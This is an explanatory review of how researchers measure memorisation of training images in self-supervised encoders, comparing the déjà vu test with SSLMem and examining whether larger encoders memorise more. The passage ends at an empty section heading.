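# Memorisation of pre-training data by self-supervised encoders, and how it grows with model size

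## What does it mean for an encoder to memorise?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Other systems use this list instead of the raw input. Photo search, for example, can compare representations to find pictures that show similar things. ResNet-50, an image network common in this research, has about 23 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and outputs 2,048 numbers per picture.

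Self-supervised learning trains encoders without labels. The training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden part of a picture from the visible part. Because unlabelled pictures are plentiful, developers can train very large encoders this way. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder with 7 billion parameters that beat specialised systems at object detection and image segmentation, even with its parameters frozen. The paper lists histopathology and medical imaging among the fields that already train encoders on their own pictures.

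Such encoders also retain details of particular training examples. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this in self-supervised image encoders, and it found that retention increased with network size and longer training. Retention needs a careful definition, which is easier to understand after seeing what the training rewards.

### Four ways to train without labels

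Most of these methods start from augmentation, which randomly changes an input, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. The encoder processes two augmented versions of the same image, usually called views, and the training loss falls as the two outputs get closer together. With this loss alone, the network could reach perfect agreement by outputting the same vector for every image, which would carry no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

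**Contrastive training** prevents it by pushing different pictures apart. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views. Each view has one partner from the same photograph, and the other $2(N-1)$ views serve as negatives. For a view $i$ with partner $j$ the loss is

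$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the network's output for a view, sim is the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small only if the partner is much closer than the negatives, so a constant output no longer pays. The choice of augmentations matters too. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell pictures apart. Distorting the colours takes that shortcut away.

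**Redundancy-reducing training** uses no negatives. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) correlates every output number for the first view with every output number for the second, across the batch, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity, so that both views of a picture give the same output and no two output numbers carry the same information. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses three separate loss terms. The first shrinks the distance between the outputs for the two views. The second rules out a constant output by penalising any output number whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1. The third penalises covariance between output numbers.

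**Self-distillation** trains one copy of a network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presented DINO, in which gradient descent updates only the student and the teacher's parameters are a slow running average of the student's. The teacher processes large crops, while the student processes both large and small ones. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output together prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running mean, which stops one dimension from dominating but encourages a uniform output, and sharpening has the opposite effect.

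**Masked reconstruction** trains an encoder without matching views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a method called MAE, which cuts a picture into patches and hides 75% of them. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels. Collapse is not a danger because no decoder can rebuild a picture from a constant vector. MAE works with a random crop and no colour changes.

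Newer objectives mainly simplify the safeguards, and the views of one picture still have to predict each other. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces negatives and teacher networks with one penalty that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) derives that target from information theory.

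That requirement leaves room for memorisation. One random crop of a photograph may contain only water, and another may contain the dam that holds the water back. The loss is lower if both give similar outputs. The network can make them somewhat similar by learning general regularities, but water appears with ducks and boats as well as dams. Learning this particular photograph would let it make the outputs more similar still.

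### What developers keep, and how they test it

In view-matching methods, the network has a main part, the backbone, and a few extra layers on top, the projector. The loss usually compares the projector's outputs rather than the representation itself. After pre-training, developers usually discard the projector and keep the backbone. Bardes and colleagues explain that their projector removes the information by which two views differ, so the backbone does not have to. Meehan and colleagues took their main measurements of memorisation from the projector's output. They found less memorisation in the backbone, but could still reconstruct some training images from it.

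The standard test of an encoder is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled examples, and measure accuracy on held-out examples. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. With a ResNet-50, Bardes and colleagues report 69.3% accuracy for SimCLR and 73.2% for both Barlow Twins and VICReg, against 76.5% for the same network trained on the labels. A probe measures how useful the representations are, but it doesn't show whether the encoder represents a picture well because of general learning or because that picture was in its training set.

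Self-supervised training also takes many epochs, or passes through the training set. Chen and colleagues compare supervised networks trained for 90 epochs with SimCLR encoders trained for up to 1,000. Barlow Twins and VICReg also use 1,000, and MAE uses 800 by default. The network therefore processes each photograph hundreds of times, though never in quite the same form.

The networks can store a good deal from these passes. A model is over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set, including accidental details. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has roughly 18 parameters per photograph. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment in which standard deep-learning methods fitted a randomly labelled ImageNet with over 90% accuracy. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks must have stored them case by case. The experiment shows that networks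 have the capacity to memorise, but not whether an encoder uses it that way on real pictures when it trains without labels.

### Memorisation without recitation

Evidence of memorisation can be very direct in language models, because they can reproduce training text at such length that no control experiment is needed to rule out coincidence. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, reproduced the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim from its first few words.

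Cooper and colleagues distinguish extraction, where a model outputs its training data, from memorisation, where the training data can be reconstructed by examining the model by any means. The broader definition suits encoders because an encoder turns a photograph into a vector, which leaves no text or picture to compare with the original. MAE produces pixels during pre-training, but its decoder is discarded afterwards. Meehan and colleagues had to train a separate generative network to turn their encoders' representations into images. Starting from a patch of water in one training photograph, they used this network to recover an image of a black swan.

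Evidence of memorisation has to come from comparing an encoder's behaviour on members, the examples in its training set, with its behaviour on non-members. A difference between the two is called a membership gap. This comparison can mislead, because the members might be easier pictures. It is cleaner to compare behaviour on the same picture between encoders trained with and without it.

Feldman's definition, which he wrote for classifiers trained on labels, does this. A training algorithm has memorised an example's label if the resulting model gets the label right, and a model trained on everything except that example probably would not. As a formula, for a training algorithm $A$, a data set $S$ and its $i$-th example $x_i$ with label $y_i$:

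$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose networks label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly 99% of the time when it is in the training data and 98% of the time when it isn't, which gives a score of 0.01. If someone has mislabelled a cat as a toaster, networks might give the label "toaster" 95% of the time with that photograph in training and 2% of the time without it, for a score of 0.93. Networks trained on these examples fit both about equally well, but memorise only the second.

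Applying the definition literally would mean retraining many times without each example in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that this would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every example was included for some networks and left out for others. With 2,000 such networks for ImageNet, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. They also tried a method that needs less computation, retraining only the last layer on top of a fixed network, but it completely failed to detect the memorised examples. They concluded that most of the memorisation happens in the deep representation, which is the part of a network that self-supervised learning trains.

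A self-supervised encoder isn't trained to predict labels, so the definition has to compare some other behaviour. Meehan and colleagues use what one can infer about the hidden part of a picture. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, use how closely the representations of an example's augmentations agree. Close agreement alone is not enough to show memorisation, because any decent encoder produces it for an easy picture. They therefore measure how much closer the agreement is in encoders trained on the picture than in encoders that were not. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, apply the same comparison to CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and their captions.

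The leave-one-out approach can miss memorisation of near-duplicate images. If a training set contains two near-identical copies of a photograph, removing one changes little, so both get low scores however much of the photograph the network has stored.

### Correlation, overfitting and a photograph of a dam

An encoder that links water to dams may just have learned something true about the world. Meehan and colleagues use the leave-one-out idea to distinguish such correlation from memorisation. They call the link correlation if other encoders, trained on similar data without the photograph, would probably make it too, and memorisation otherwise. A reference model is an encoder that did not train on the photograph, and so shows what can be inferred from correlation alone.

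Two photographs of dams illustrate the difference. Meehan and colleagues trained two SimCLR encoders on separate parts of ImageNet, and only the first encoder's part included these photographs. They took a crop from each photograph that left out the labelled object, then found the pictures in a third, separate collection with the most similar representations. One crop included a concrete structure of a kind that often appears in pictures of dams, and both encoders placed it among dams. The other crop showed only water. The second encoder placed it near other things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, which is a sensible match for a crop of water. The first encoder, which had trained on the photograph, placed it among dams.

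Nothing visible in that patch of water suggests a dam, so the encoder very likely learned the link by training on the photograph. But the example was chosen as an illustration and compares only one pair of encoders, and two training runs can differ by chance. The reference model was also trained on entirely different photographs, whereas the strict definition would remove only this one from the training set. A second picture of the same reservoir in the first encoder's training set could therefore have produced the same result. Measuring how common the effect is requires counts over many photographs.

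Overfitting normally describes a whole model that does better on its training data than on new data, while memorisation is a property of a single example. The two are closely related for classifiers trained with labels, where Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, in expectation over data sets. He also argues that memorising rare examples can make a model more accurate on new ones, so memorisation, unlike overfitting, is not necessarily a fault.

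Overfitting and memorisation are less closely linked in encoders. The natural check for overfitting is to compare a linear probe's accuracy on the training images with its accuracy on new ones, but Meehan and colleagues found that this comparison fails to reveal the memorisation they measured. A probe tests whether an image's category can be predicted from its representation. This can work about as well for new images as for training images even if the encoder has memorised that a particular patch of water appeared with a particular dam in training.

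## How is memorisation in an encoder measured?

Researchers mostly measure memorisation in encoders with the déjà vu test (2023), which is based on inferring a picture's hidden object, and SSLMem (2024), which is based on agreement between augmentations. Both need a reference model but differ in nearly every other way, and they give opposite rankings on one type of encoder.

### The two-model déjà vu test

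Meehan and colleagues divide ImageNet's training photographs into sets. They train the target encoder, the one under test, on set A, and a reference encoder on set B with the same method and settings. Neither encoder is trained on set X, which contains 500,000 labelled photographs. The researchers use set X to translate a representation into the name of an object.

For a photograph in A, the test has four steps:

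1. Cut out the background. ImageNet supplies boxes that mark the labelled object in some of its photographs. The researchers take the largest crop that touches none of these boxes, and skip the photograph if the crop is smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.
2. Compute the crop's representation with the target encoder, and find the 100 photographs in X with the closest representations.
3. Take the most common label among those 100 neighbours as the inferred object.
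4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the reference encoder, which has its own representations of the crop and of X.

The encoders never train on labels, so a correct answer depends on where the encoder places the crop among the photographs in X. With 300 training photographs per category, any number of neighbours between 50 and 300 worked well. Meehan and colleagues chose 100 because their smallest training set had 100 photographs per category.

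The reference encoder's accuracy is well above the one in 1,000 expected from random guessing, because backgrounds contain real clues. Memorisation is the target encoder's accuracy minus the reference encoder's.

For most of their comparisons, Meehan and colleagues look only at the crops with the clearest answers. They measure confidence by the entropy of the neighbours' labels, which is low when the neighbours agree. If 90 neighbours share one label and the other ten share another, the entropy is 0.33. If ten labels have ten neighbours each, it is 2.30. The déjà vu score is then

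$$\text{score} = \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{A's most confident } 20\%) - \mathrm{acc}_B(\text{B's most confident } 20\%)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_A$ and $\mathrm{acc}_B$ are the shares of correct labels with the target and the reference encoder. Suppose the test covers 10,000 photographs. If the target encoder gives the right label for 1,200 of its 2,000 most confident crops, and the reference encoder for 600 of its own 2,000, the score is 60% minus 30%, or 30 percentage points. The researchers then swap the roles of the two encoders, run the test on the photographs in B, and average the results.

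The 2,000 crops can differ between the two encoders, because each selection uses that encoder's own confidence. The score therefore describes how much better someone could do by picking the most promising targets with each encoder, rather than the average effect on a fixed set of images. Meehan and colleagues chose the 20% cut-off because the gap for VICReg is roughly at its largest there, so the score is close to the maximum for that method. The score works well for comparing encoders, but it overstates how much an encoder memorises about a typical training image.

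### Sorting the photographs

To estimate how many photographs an encoder has memorised, Meehan and colleagues drop the confidence cut-off and compare both encoders on the same picture. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Reference encoder gives the right label | Reference encoder gives a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Target encoder gives the right label** | Correlated | Memorised |
| **Target encoder gives a wrong label** | Misrepresented | Unassociated |

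The misrepresented photographs are useful as a control. Although the target encoder trained on them, it did worse on them than an encoder that did not, which Meehan and colleagues attribute to chance. Chance should favour the target encoder about as often, so some photographs in the memorised group must be there by luck too. For VICReg encoders trained for 1,000 epochs, the memorised group was over 15% of the photographs and the misrepresented group under 5%. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

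The subtraction corrects the total, but up to a third of the photographs in the memorised group could still be lucky guesses, and the test cannot identify which ones.

The count also leaves out any detail that ImageNet's labels do not cover. ImageNet has a single category for badgers, but with the target encoder, background crops from two training photographs of European badgers had European badgers as their neighbours in X, and crops from two photographs of American badgers had American ones. These examples show that an encoder can store more than the test measures, since all four photographs count only as "badger" in the score. Meehan and colleagues picked them by hand, so the examples don't show how common such detail is.

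Many data sets have no boxes around objects. For these, Meehan and colleagues tried using the lower left corner of each picture as the background. The trends stayed the same, but the measured memorisation was slightly lower because some corners include part of the object, which lets the reference encoder find the right label too.

A bigger complication is that the result depends on which layer is measured. The main scores use the projector's output. For VICReg, nearly all of the effect arises in the last two layers of the projector, and the déjà vu score at the backbone is close to zero. SimCLR scores lower than VICReg at the projector but clearly higher at the backbone, where its score is about as high as at its projector. Since developers usually keep only the backbone, the projector scores are a better guide to how much a network memorises during training than to what someone could infer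 from the released encoder.

### Replacing the second encoder

The two-model test requires holding back part of the data and training a second encoder from scratch. This takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible for a public encoder that has already trained on all of ImageNet. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the target encoder and its neighbours in X but replaces the reference encoder with a simple classifier.

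They justify the replacement with a slightly different definition of memorisation. Let $v$ be a photograph's background, $t$ the label of its object, and $\mu(t'\mid v)$ the probability that a picture with this background has label $t'$. An encoder $f$ has memorised the photograph if some predictor $h$ satisfies

$$h(f,v)=t \quad\text{although}\quad \arg\max_{t'}\,\mu(t'\mid v)\neq t$$

In words, the encoder helps one recover the right label even though that label is not the best guess from the background. Feldman's leave-one-out definition requires retraining without the photograph, while this one requires only a good estimate of which objects go with which backgrounds. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that the two definitions give similar totals for models that generalise well, although they can give different results for single pictures. The results probably differ for near-identical copies,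 which the leave-one-out definition can miss but the definition based on $\mu$ may still catch.

They try two kinds of classifier as the reference. One is a ResNet50 trained with labels to predict the object from the background crop. The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which needs much less computation. An object detector first lists the things visible in the crop, and the classifier combines them as if each were independent evidence:

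$$P(t\mid v)=P(t)\prod_{k}\frac{P(o_k\mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

Here $o_k$ is a detected object, $P(o_k)$ is how often it appears in backgrounds overall, and $P(o_k\mid t)$ is how often it appears in backgrounds of pictures with label $t$. To take invented numbers, suppose one picture in 1,000 has the label "microwave", and the detector finds a stove in 0.3% of all backgrounds but in 30% of the backgrounds of microwave pictures. A stove in the crop then raises the probability of "microwave" a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. If no other label is more probable, the classifier predicts "microwave", and the link counts as correlation in the test. These classifiers did pick up a correlation between stoves and microwaves on ImageNet.

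By contrast, both versions of the test count the black swan photograph from the original study as memorised. In a slide presentation of the method, Kokhlikyan and colleagues show that the target encoder's neighbours indicate "black swan", while a reference encoder's neighbours indicate "water snake". The two classifiers predict "water snake" and "fish", so none of the references identifies the swan.

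The reference classifiers learn from 300,000 ImageNet photographs, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues measure memorisation on another 300,000, which the classifiers cannot have memorised. Each data set needs only one classifier, which can be used for every encoder trained on that data. This made it possible to test public encoders for the first time.

With the ResNet50 as the reference, the total scores for VICReg and Barlow Twins are close to those of the two-model test, and both tests give DINO much lower scores. With naive Bayes, the score depends on how many detected objects the classifier may use. More objects make the classifier more accurate, so the test attributes more of the encoder's correct answers to correlation, and the score falls. Any déjà vu score depends on its reference in this way. A weak reference leaves many correct answers unexplained, and the test counts them as memorisation.

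The reference models agree on only about 40% of individual photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that the one-model test can overestimate memorisation because a classifier may miss correlations that a self-supervised encoder would find. They also describe classifier errors, such as naming something in the background instead of the object that usually appears with it.

The two-model test has much the same weakness. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues used VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO encoders as references, the overlap between the photographs these encoders labelled correctly was also only about 40%. A photograph can therefore move from "memorised" to "correlated" because the researcher picked another reference. Agreement is better for strong correlations: the ResNet50 was also right for 58% of the photographs that all three encoders labelled correctly, and for 86% when considering only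 the most confident predictions. Déjà vu totals are thus fairly robust to the choice of reference, but a single photograph's classification is weak evidence unless several references support it.

### SSLMem: agreement with and without the image

Every version of the déjà vu test on images needs labelled pictures similar to the training data. It also assumes that each picture has a main object and that a crop can exclude it. Wang and colleagues object that self-supervised learning is meant for data without labels, that some methods do not use cropping, and that many uses of encoders, such as estimating depth, do not involve a single category per picture. Their alternative, SSLMem, uses only representations.

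It starts from the alignment loss, the average distance between the representations of two random augmentations $x'$ and $x''$ of one image $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',x''\sim \mathrm{Aug}(x)}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big]$$

$\mathrm{Aug}(x)$ is the set of possible augmentations and $d$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. SSLMem is the alignment loss under encoders $g$ trained without the image, minus the loss under encoders $f$ trained with it:

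$$\mathrm{SSLMem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{A}(S\setminus x)}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)$$

As in Feldman's formula, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm, $S$ is the training set, and the averages run over the randomness of training.

Suppose that an image has an alignment loss of 0.20 when it is in the training set and 0.55 when it is not. Its score is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. An easier image might have losses of 0.20 and 0.22, and a score of 0.02. The encoder trained on both images aligns their augmentations equally well, but only the first image had to be in the training set for that to happen. Typical pictures tend to get low scores because their crops resemble crops of other pictures. For example, a reference encoder trained on many red cars will align two crops of a new red car quite well. It aligns the crops of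 an unusual picture less well because its training set contained nothing similar.

Retraining encoders for every image would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues test thousands of images at once. Their main example is CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories. They split its 50,000 training images into 40,000 shared images, 5,000 candidates and 5,000 replacements. They train encoder $f$ on the shared images and the candidates, and encoder $g$ on the shared images and the replacements. For each candidate, they compare the two encoders' alignment loss, averaged over five random augmentations. They repeat the experiment three times from different random starting points.

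Wang and colleagues replaced the candidates rather than leaving them out because training $g$ on 10% less data made it worse at aligning images in general, which would have raised every candidate's score. They also decided against using entirely separate training sets, as the déjà vu test does, because differences would then be harder to attribute to particular images.

The experiment only approximates the formula, because it exchanges 5,000 images while the formula removes one. If two candidates are near-duplicates, the exchange removes both, and both can get high scores that strict leave-one-out training would not give them. The average score seems to change little with the exact split. For SimCLR, it was 0.337 with 2,500 candidates, 0.339 with 5,000 and 0.325 with 10,000.

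The choice of augmentations during measurement makes a somewhat larger difference. Wang and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder and measured its score with several kinds of augmentation. The original training augmentations gave 0.339, added noise gave 0.321, and removing colour gave 0.298. The gap between 0.339 and 0.298 is well outside the reported error margins of 0.011 and 0.006, although they treat the results as equivalent. SSLMem averages are therefore easiest to compare when they were measured with the same augmentations.

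SSLMem measures only how close the views of one image are to each other, not how far they are from other images. Wang and colleagues left out the distance from other images because it describes the whole collection of representations rather than a single example. Later measures for encoders that handle several kinds of data include it. CLIPMem, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for image-caption pairs, takes the similarity between an image and its own caption and subtracts their similarities to unrelated captions and images. It then compares encoders trained with and without the pair. *MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of data types, such as video, sound and text together. The basic design of two models and a swapped set of candidates has stayed the same since 2024.

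### Two scales for one score

A raw difference of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how large distances usually are in that encoder. SSLMem also uses the encoder's full output, whose size varies widely, from 49,344 numbers for the smallest vision transformer in the 2024 experiments to 100,352 for a ResNet50 and 151,296 for a larger transformer. Wang and colleagues therefore first scale each representation to length 1. They then divide each image's difference by the range of differences (the largest minus the smallest), so scores lie between −1 and 1.

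Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, use a different scale in order to compare the layers of a network. They divide the difference by the sum of the two losses:

$$\mathrm{SSLMem}'(x)=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)}$$

This score is described as running from 0 to 1, but it is negative whenever the reference encoder aligns an image better than the target encoder does.

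The two scales can rank images in opposite orders. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the differences in the whole experiment run from −0.30 to 0.40, a range of 0.70. The first image is the one from the example above.

| Image | Loss with the image in training | Loss without it | Difference | Divided by range | Divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
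| 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Dividing by the range gives images 1 and 2 the same score, because the score then depends only on the difference. Dividing by the sum gives image 1 twice the score of image 2, because training removed a larger share of its loss. Image 3 has the lowest score on one scale and the highest on the other. Dividing by the range measures the absolute change in distance, and dividing by the sum measures the relative change. Neither is wrong, as the word "memorisation" doesn't specify which change matters.

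Another drawback of dividing by the range is that each image's score depends on the other images. If one unusual image raised the largest difference from 0.40 to 0.70, the range would grow to 1.00, and the score of image 1 would drop from 0.50 to 0.35 even though both its losses stayed the same. Measuring more images also tends to widen the range, because extreme differences become more likely.

This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. Suppose a small encoder has an average difference of 0.12 and a range of 0.40, and a large one has an average difference of 0.15 and a range of 0.60. The large encoder changes more in response to its training images, but its normalised score is 0.25, against 0.30 for the small one. In other cases, normalised scores could just as easily exaggerate the effect of size. Detecting either distortion would require the raw differences and their spread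 as well as the normalised averages.

The published averages are nevertheless nearly the same on the two scales. For ResNet50 encoders trained on ImageNet, dividing by the range gives 0.301 for SimCLR and 0.311 for DINO. Dividing by the sum gives 0.302 for SimCLR and 0.311 for DINO at the deepest layer that Wang and colleagues list in the localisation study. The formulas do not require the averages to match, so this agreement may not extend to other encoders, and it does not hold for individual images.

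### Does SSLMem behave as it should?

The four-way split of the data allows a direct check of SSLMem. If it works, candidates should score above zero, because only $f$ trained on them, and replacements should score below zero by a similar amount. Shared images should average zero, as should images from a separate test set that neither encoder trained on, because neither encoder has an advantage on either set.

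Wang and colleagues ran this check with a small MAE encoder on CIFAR10. Candidates averaged 0.31, replacements −0.31 and shared images almost exactly 0. The 5,000 images that neither encoder trained on averaged 0.10, which they note is significantly above zero but far below the candidates' score. They attribute the difference between these images and the shared ones to the fact that both encoders trained on the shared images.

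That accounts for a difference between the two groups, but not for its direction. Both encoders trained on the same number of images of the same kind, so there is no obvious reason why $f$ should align new images better than $g$. The 0.10 remains unexplained even if $f$ is the better encoder, because that advantage should also have raised the scores of the replacements, which are almost a mirror image of the candidates' scores.

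This doesn't undermine the main finding, because 0.31 is three times as large and the replacements independently support it. But zero is not a safe baseline, since a group of images could average 0.10 without any of them having been in the training set. Researchers should therefore report the score of unseen images next to that of the candidates. CLIPMem did better on the same check, with Wang and colleagues finding similar scores for unseen pairs and shared pairs.

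Another way to test SSLMem is to check whether it picks out the same images as an established measure. Wang and colleagues trained two ResNet50 classifiers with labels and scored 5,000 candidate images using a version of Feldman's label-based measure. They then removed the final layer and computed SSLMem from the representations. Five of the ten highest-scoring images were the same. Among the top 200, the overlap was 44%, compared with about 4% for random selection. The two measures clearly detect something in common, even though SSLMem doesn't use labels.

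Rankings from different self-supervised methods agree only weakly. Across the 5,000 candidates, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between MAE and DINO encoders of the same design was 0.235. This means the two encoders agree on which of two randomly chosen images has the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in memorisation, since the methods train on different tasks, and some may be noise from training. As with déjà vu, averages over thousands of images are more reliable than the score of any one image.

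The déjà vu test sorts images into memorised and not memorised, but SSLMem does not, because Wang and colleagues thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. SSLMem also doesn't show what the encoder has stored about an image. A high déjà vu score means that someone could work out a hidden object, whereas a high SSLMem score means only that training on the image made the encoder's outputs for its augmentations more similar. And because SSLMem needs a second encoder whose training data differs in a known way, it cannot be applied to a public encoder as it stands, unlike the one-model déjà vu test.

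### Opposite rankings for masked autoencoders

The two measures capture different behaviour, so they can rank encoders differently, as they do for MAE. Wang and colleagues applied both to encoders trained with three methods. Their déjà vu figure is the share of images that the test classifies as memorised, not the score on the most confident 20%.

| Method | SSLMem, CIFAR10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet |
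|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 ± 0.013 | 27.4% ± 1.5 | 0.271 ± 0.004 | 21.3% ± 0.3 |
| DINO | 0.334 ± 0.010 | 25.5% ± 1.0 | 0.309 ± 0.015 | 20.1% ± 0.6 |
| VICReg | 0.334 ± 0.012 | 25.2% ± 0.5 | 0.311 ± 0.010 | 20.6% ± 1.1 |

On both data sets, MAE has the lowest SSLMem score and the highest déjà vu figure. Wang and colleagues suspect that MAE's training task is the cause. To fill in the hidden patches, MAE often has to predict an object from fragments of background, and the déjà vu test relies on the same link between background and object. DINO and VICReg use other augmentations, such as colour changes, which the test is less able to exploit.

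This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis, and it needs a further assumption. If masking only taught the encoder which objects usually appear with which backgrounds, a reference encoder trained with MAE would learn the same thing, and the comparison would cancel it out. The explanation works only if masking also strengthens links within individual training pictures, or if the comparison fails to remove all of the correlation.

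The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the rankings. On ImageNet, MAE's déjà vu score is only 0.7 percentage points above VICReg's, which has a margin of error of 1.1 points, although Wang and colleagues call MAE's déjà vu figures much higher than the others. On CIFAR10, the margins for MAE and DINO overlap. MAE's low SSLMem score on ImageNet is better supported, since it differs from the other two by more than the margins of error.

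The déjà vu figures for DINO and VICReg are nearly equal here, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues found much less déjà vu memorisation in DINO than in VICReg. The two groups used different training runs and different summary figures, and either could explain the discrepancy. A ranking of training methods by memorisation therefore holds only for a particular measure and set-up, and there is little evidence that MAE memorises more or less than the other methods.

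## Do encoders with more parameters memorise more?

In the studies that compared image encoders of different sizes, the largest encoder memorised more than the smallest. Meehan and colleagues found this in 2023 with the déjà vu test, and Wang and colleagues found it in 2024 with SSLMem. But the effect is small in the 2024 figures, and an encoder's accuracy predicts its SSLMem score better than its parameter count does. The 2023 result is also limited because it comes from the projector, which developers usually throw away.

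### Déjà vu scores from ResNet18 to ViT-Large

Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg encoders with eight backbones. Four were ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters across a picture. The other four were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. The ResNets range from about 11 million parameters (ResNet18) to 42 million (ResNet101), and the ViTs from about 5.5 million (ViT-Tiny) to 300 million (ViT-Large).

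The déjà vu score rose with model size for both ResNets and ViTs, and the increase was steeper for the ResNets. ResNet18 and ResNet34 memorised less than ResNet50 and ResNet101, which had similar scores. Meehan and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so the exact slopes cannot be calculated.

Parameter count explains this pattern only in part. A ResNet34 and a ResNet50 are nearly the same size, with about 21 million and 23 million parameters, yet they fall on opposite sides of the divide. A ResNet101 has almost twice as many parameters as a ResNet50 but memorises about as much. The largest ViT has 55 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with less than four times for the ResNets, yet the ViTs show the weaker trend.

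Other features of a ResNet change along with its parameter count. A ResNet34 outputs 512 numbers per picture, while a ResNet50 and a ResNet101 each output 2,048. The two larger networks also use a different internal block. Either difference could produce a jump between ResNet34 and ResNet50 and little change afterwards. Meehan and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so their result is stronger evidence about larger networks within a family than about parameter count itself.

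### SSLMem from 11 to 69 million parameters

Wang and colleagues trained three SimCLR encoders on CIFAR10, a dataset of very small photographs, and published the SSLMem scores they measured on the output of the backbone. The Wide ResNet50 in their comparison is a ResNet50 with wider internal layers.

| Backbone | Parameters | SSLMem | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 0.315 ± 0.013 | 71.1% |
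| ResNet50 | 25 million | 0.339 ± 0.011 | 77.1% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 69 million | 0.350 ± 0.008 | 81.2% |

(Their count of 25 million for the ResNet50 is a little above the 23 million given earlier, probably because it includes the final classification layer that encoders do without.)

Sizes like these are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step. From the smallest encoder to the largest, the slope is

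$$\frac{0.350-0.315}{\log_{10}(69/11)}\approx 0.044$$

SSLMem rises by about 0.04 with a tenfold increase in parameters and by about 0.013 with a doubling. The increase from doubling is no larger than the error margin on a single score.

The margins are standard deviations over three training runs. The ranges for the ResNet50 and the Wide ResNet50 overlap, so these runs do not show that going from 25 to 69 million parameters made a difference. The ranges for the ResNet18 and the ResNet50 just touch, at 0.328. Only the smallest and the largest encoder have clearly separate ranges.

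The slope also flattens, from 0.067 per tenfold increase in parameters between the ResNet18 and the ResNet50 to 0.025 between the ResNet50 and the Wide ResNet50. With three points and these margins, the flattening could be noise, but it resembles the déjà vu result, where the score rose up to the ResNet50 and then changed little.

Wang and colleagues report these scores only after dividing by the range of differences, and this division may account for part of the slope or hide a larger effect.

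### The smallest network breaks the order

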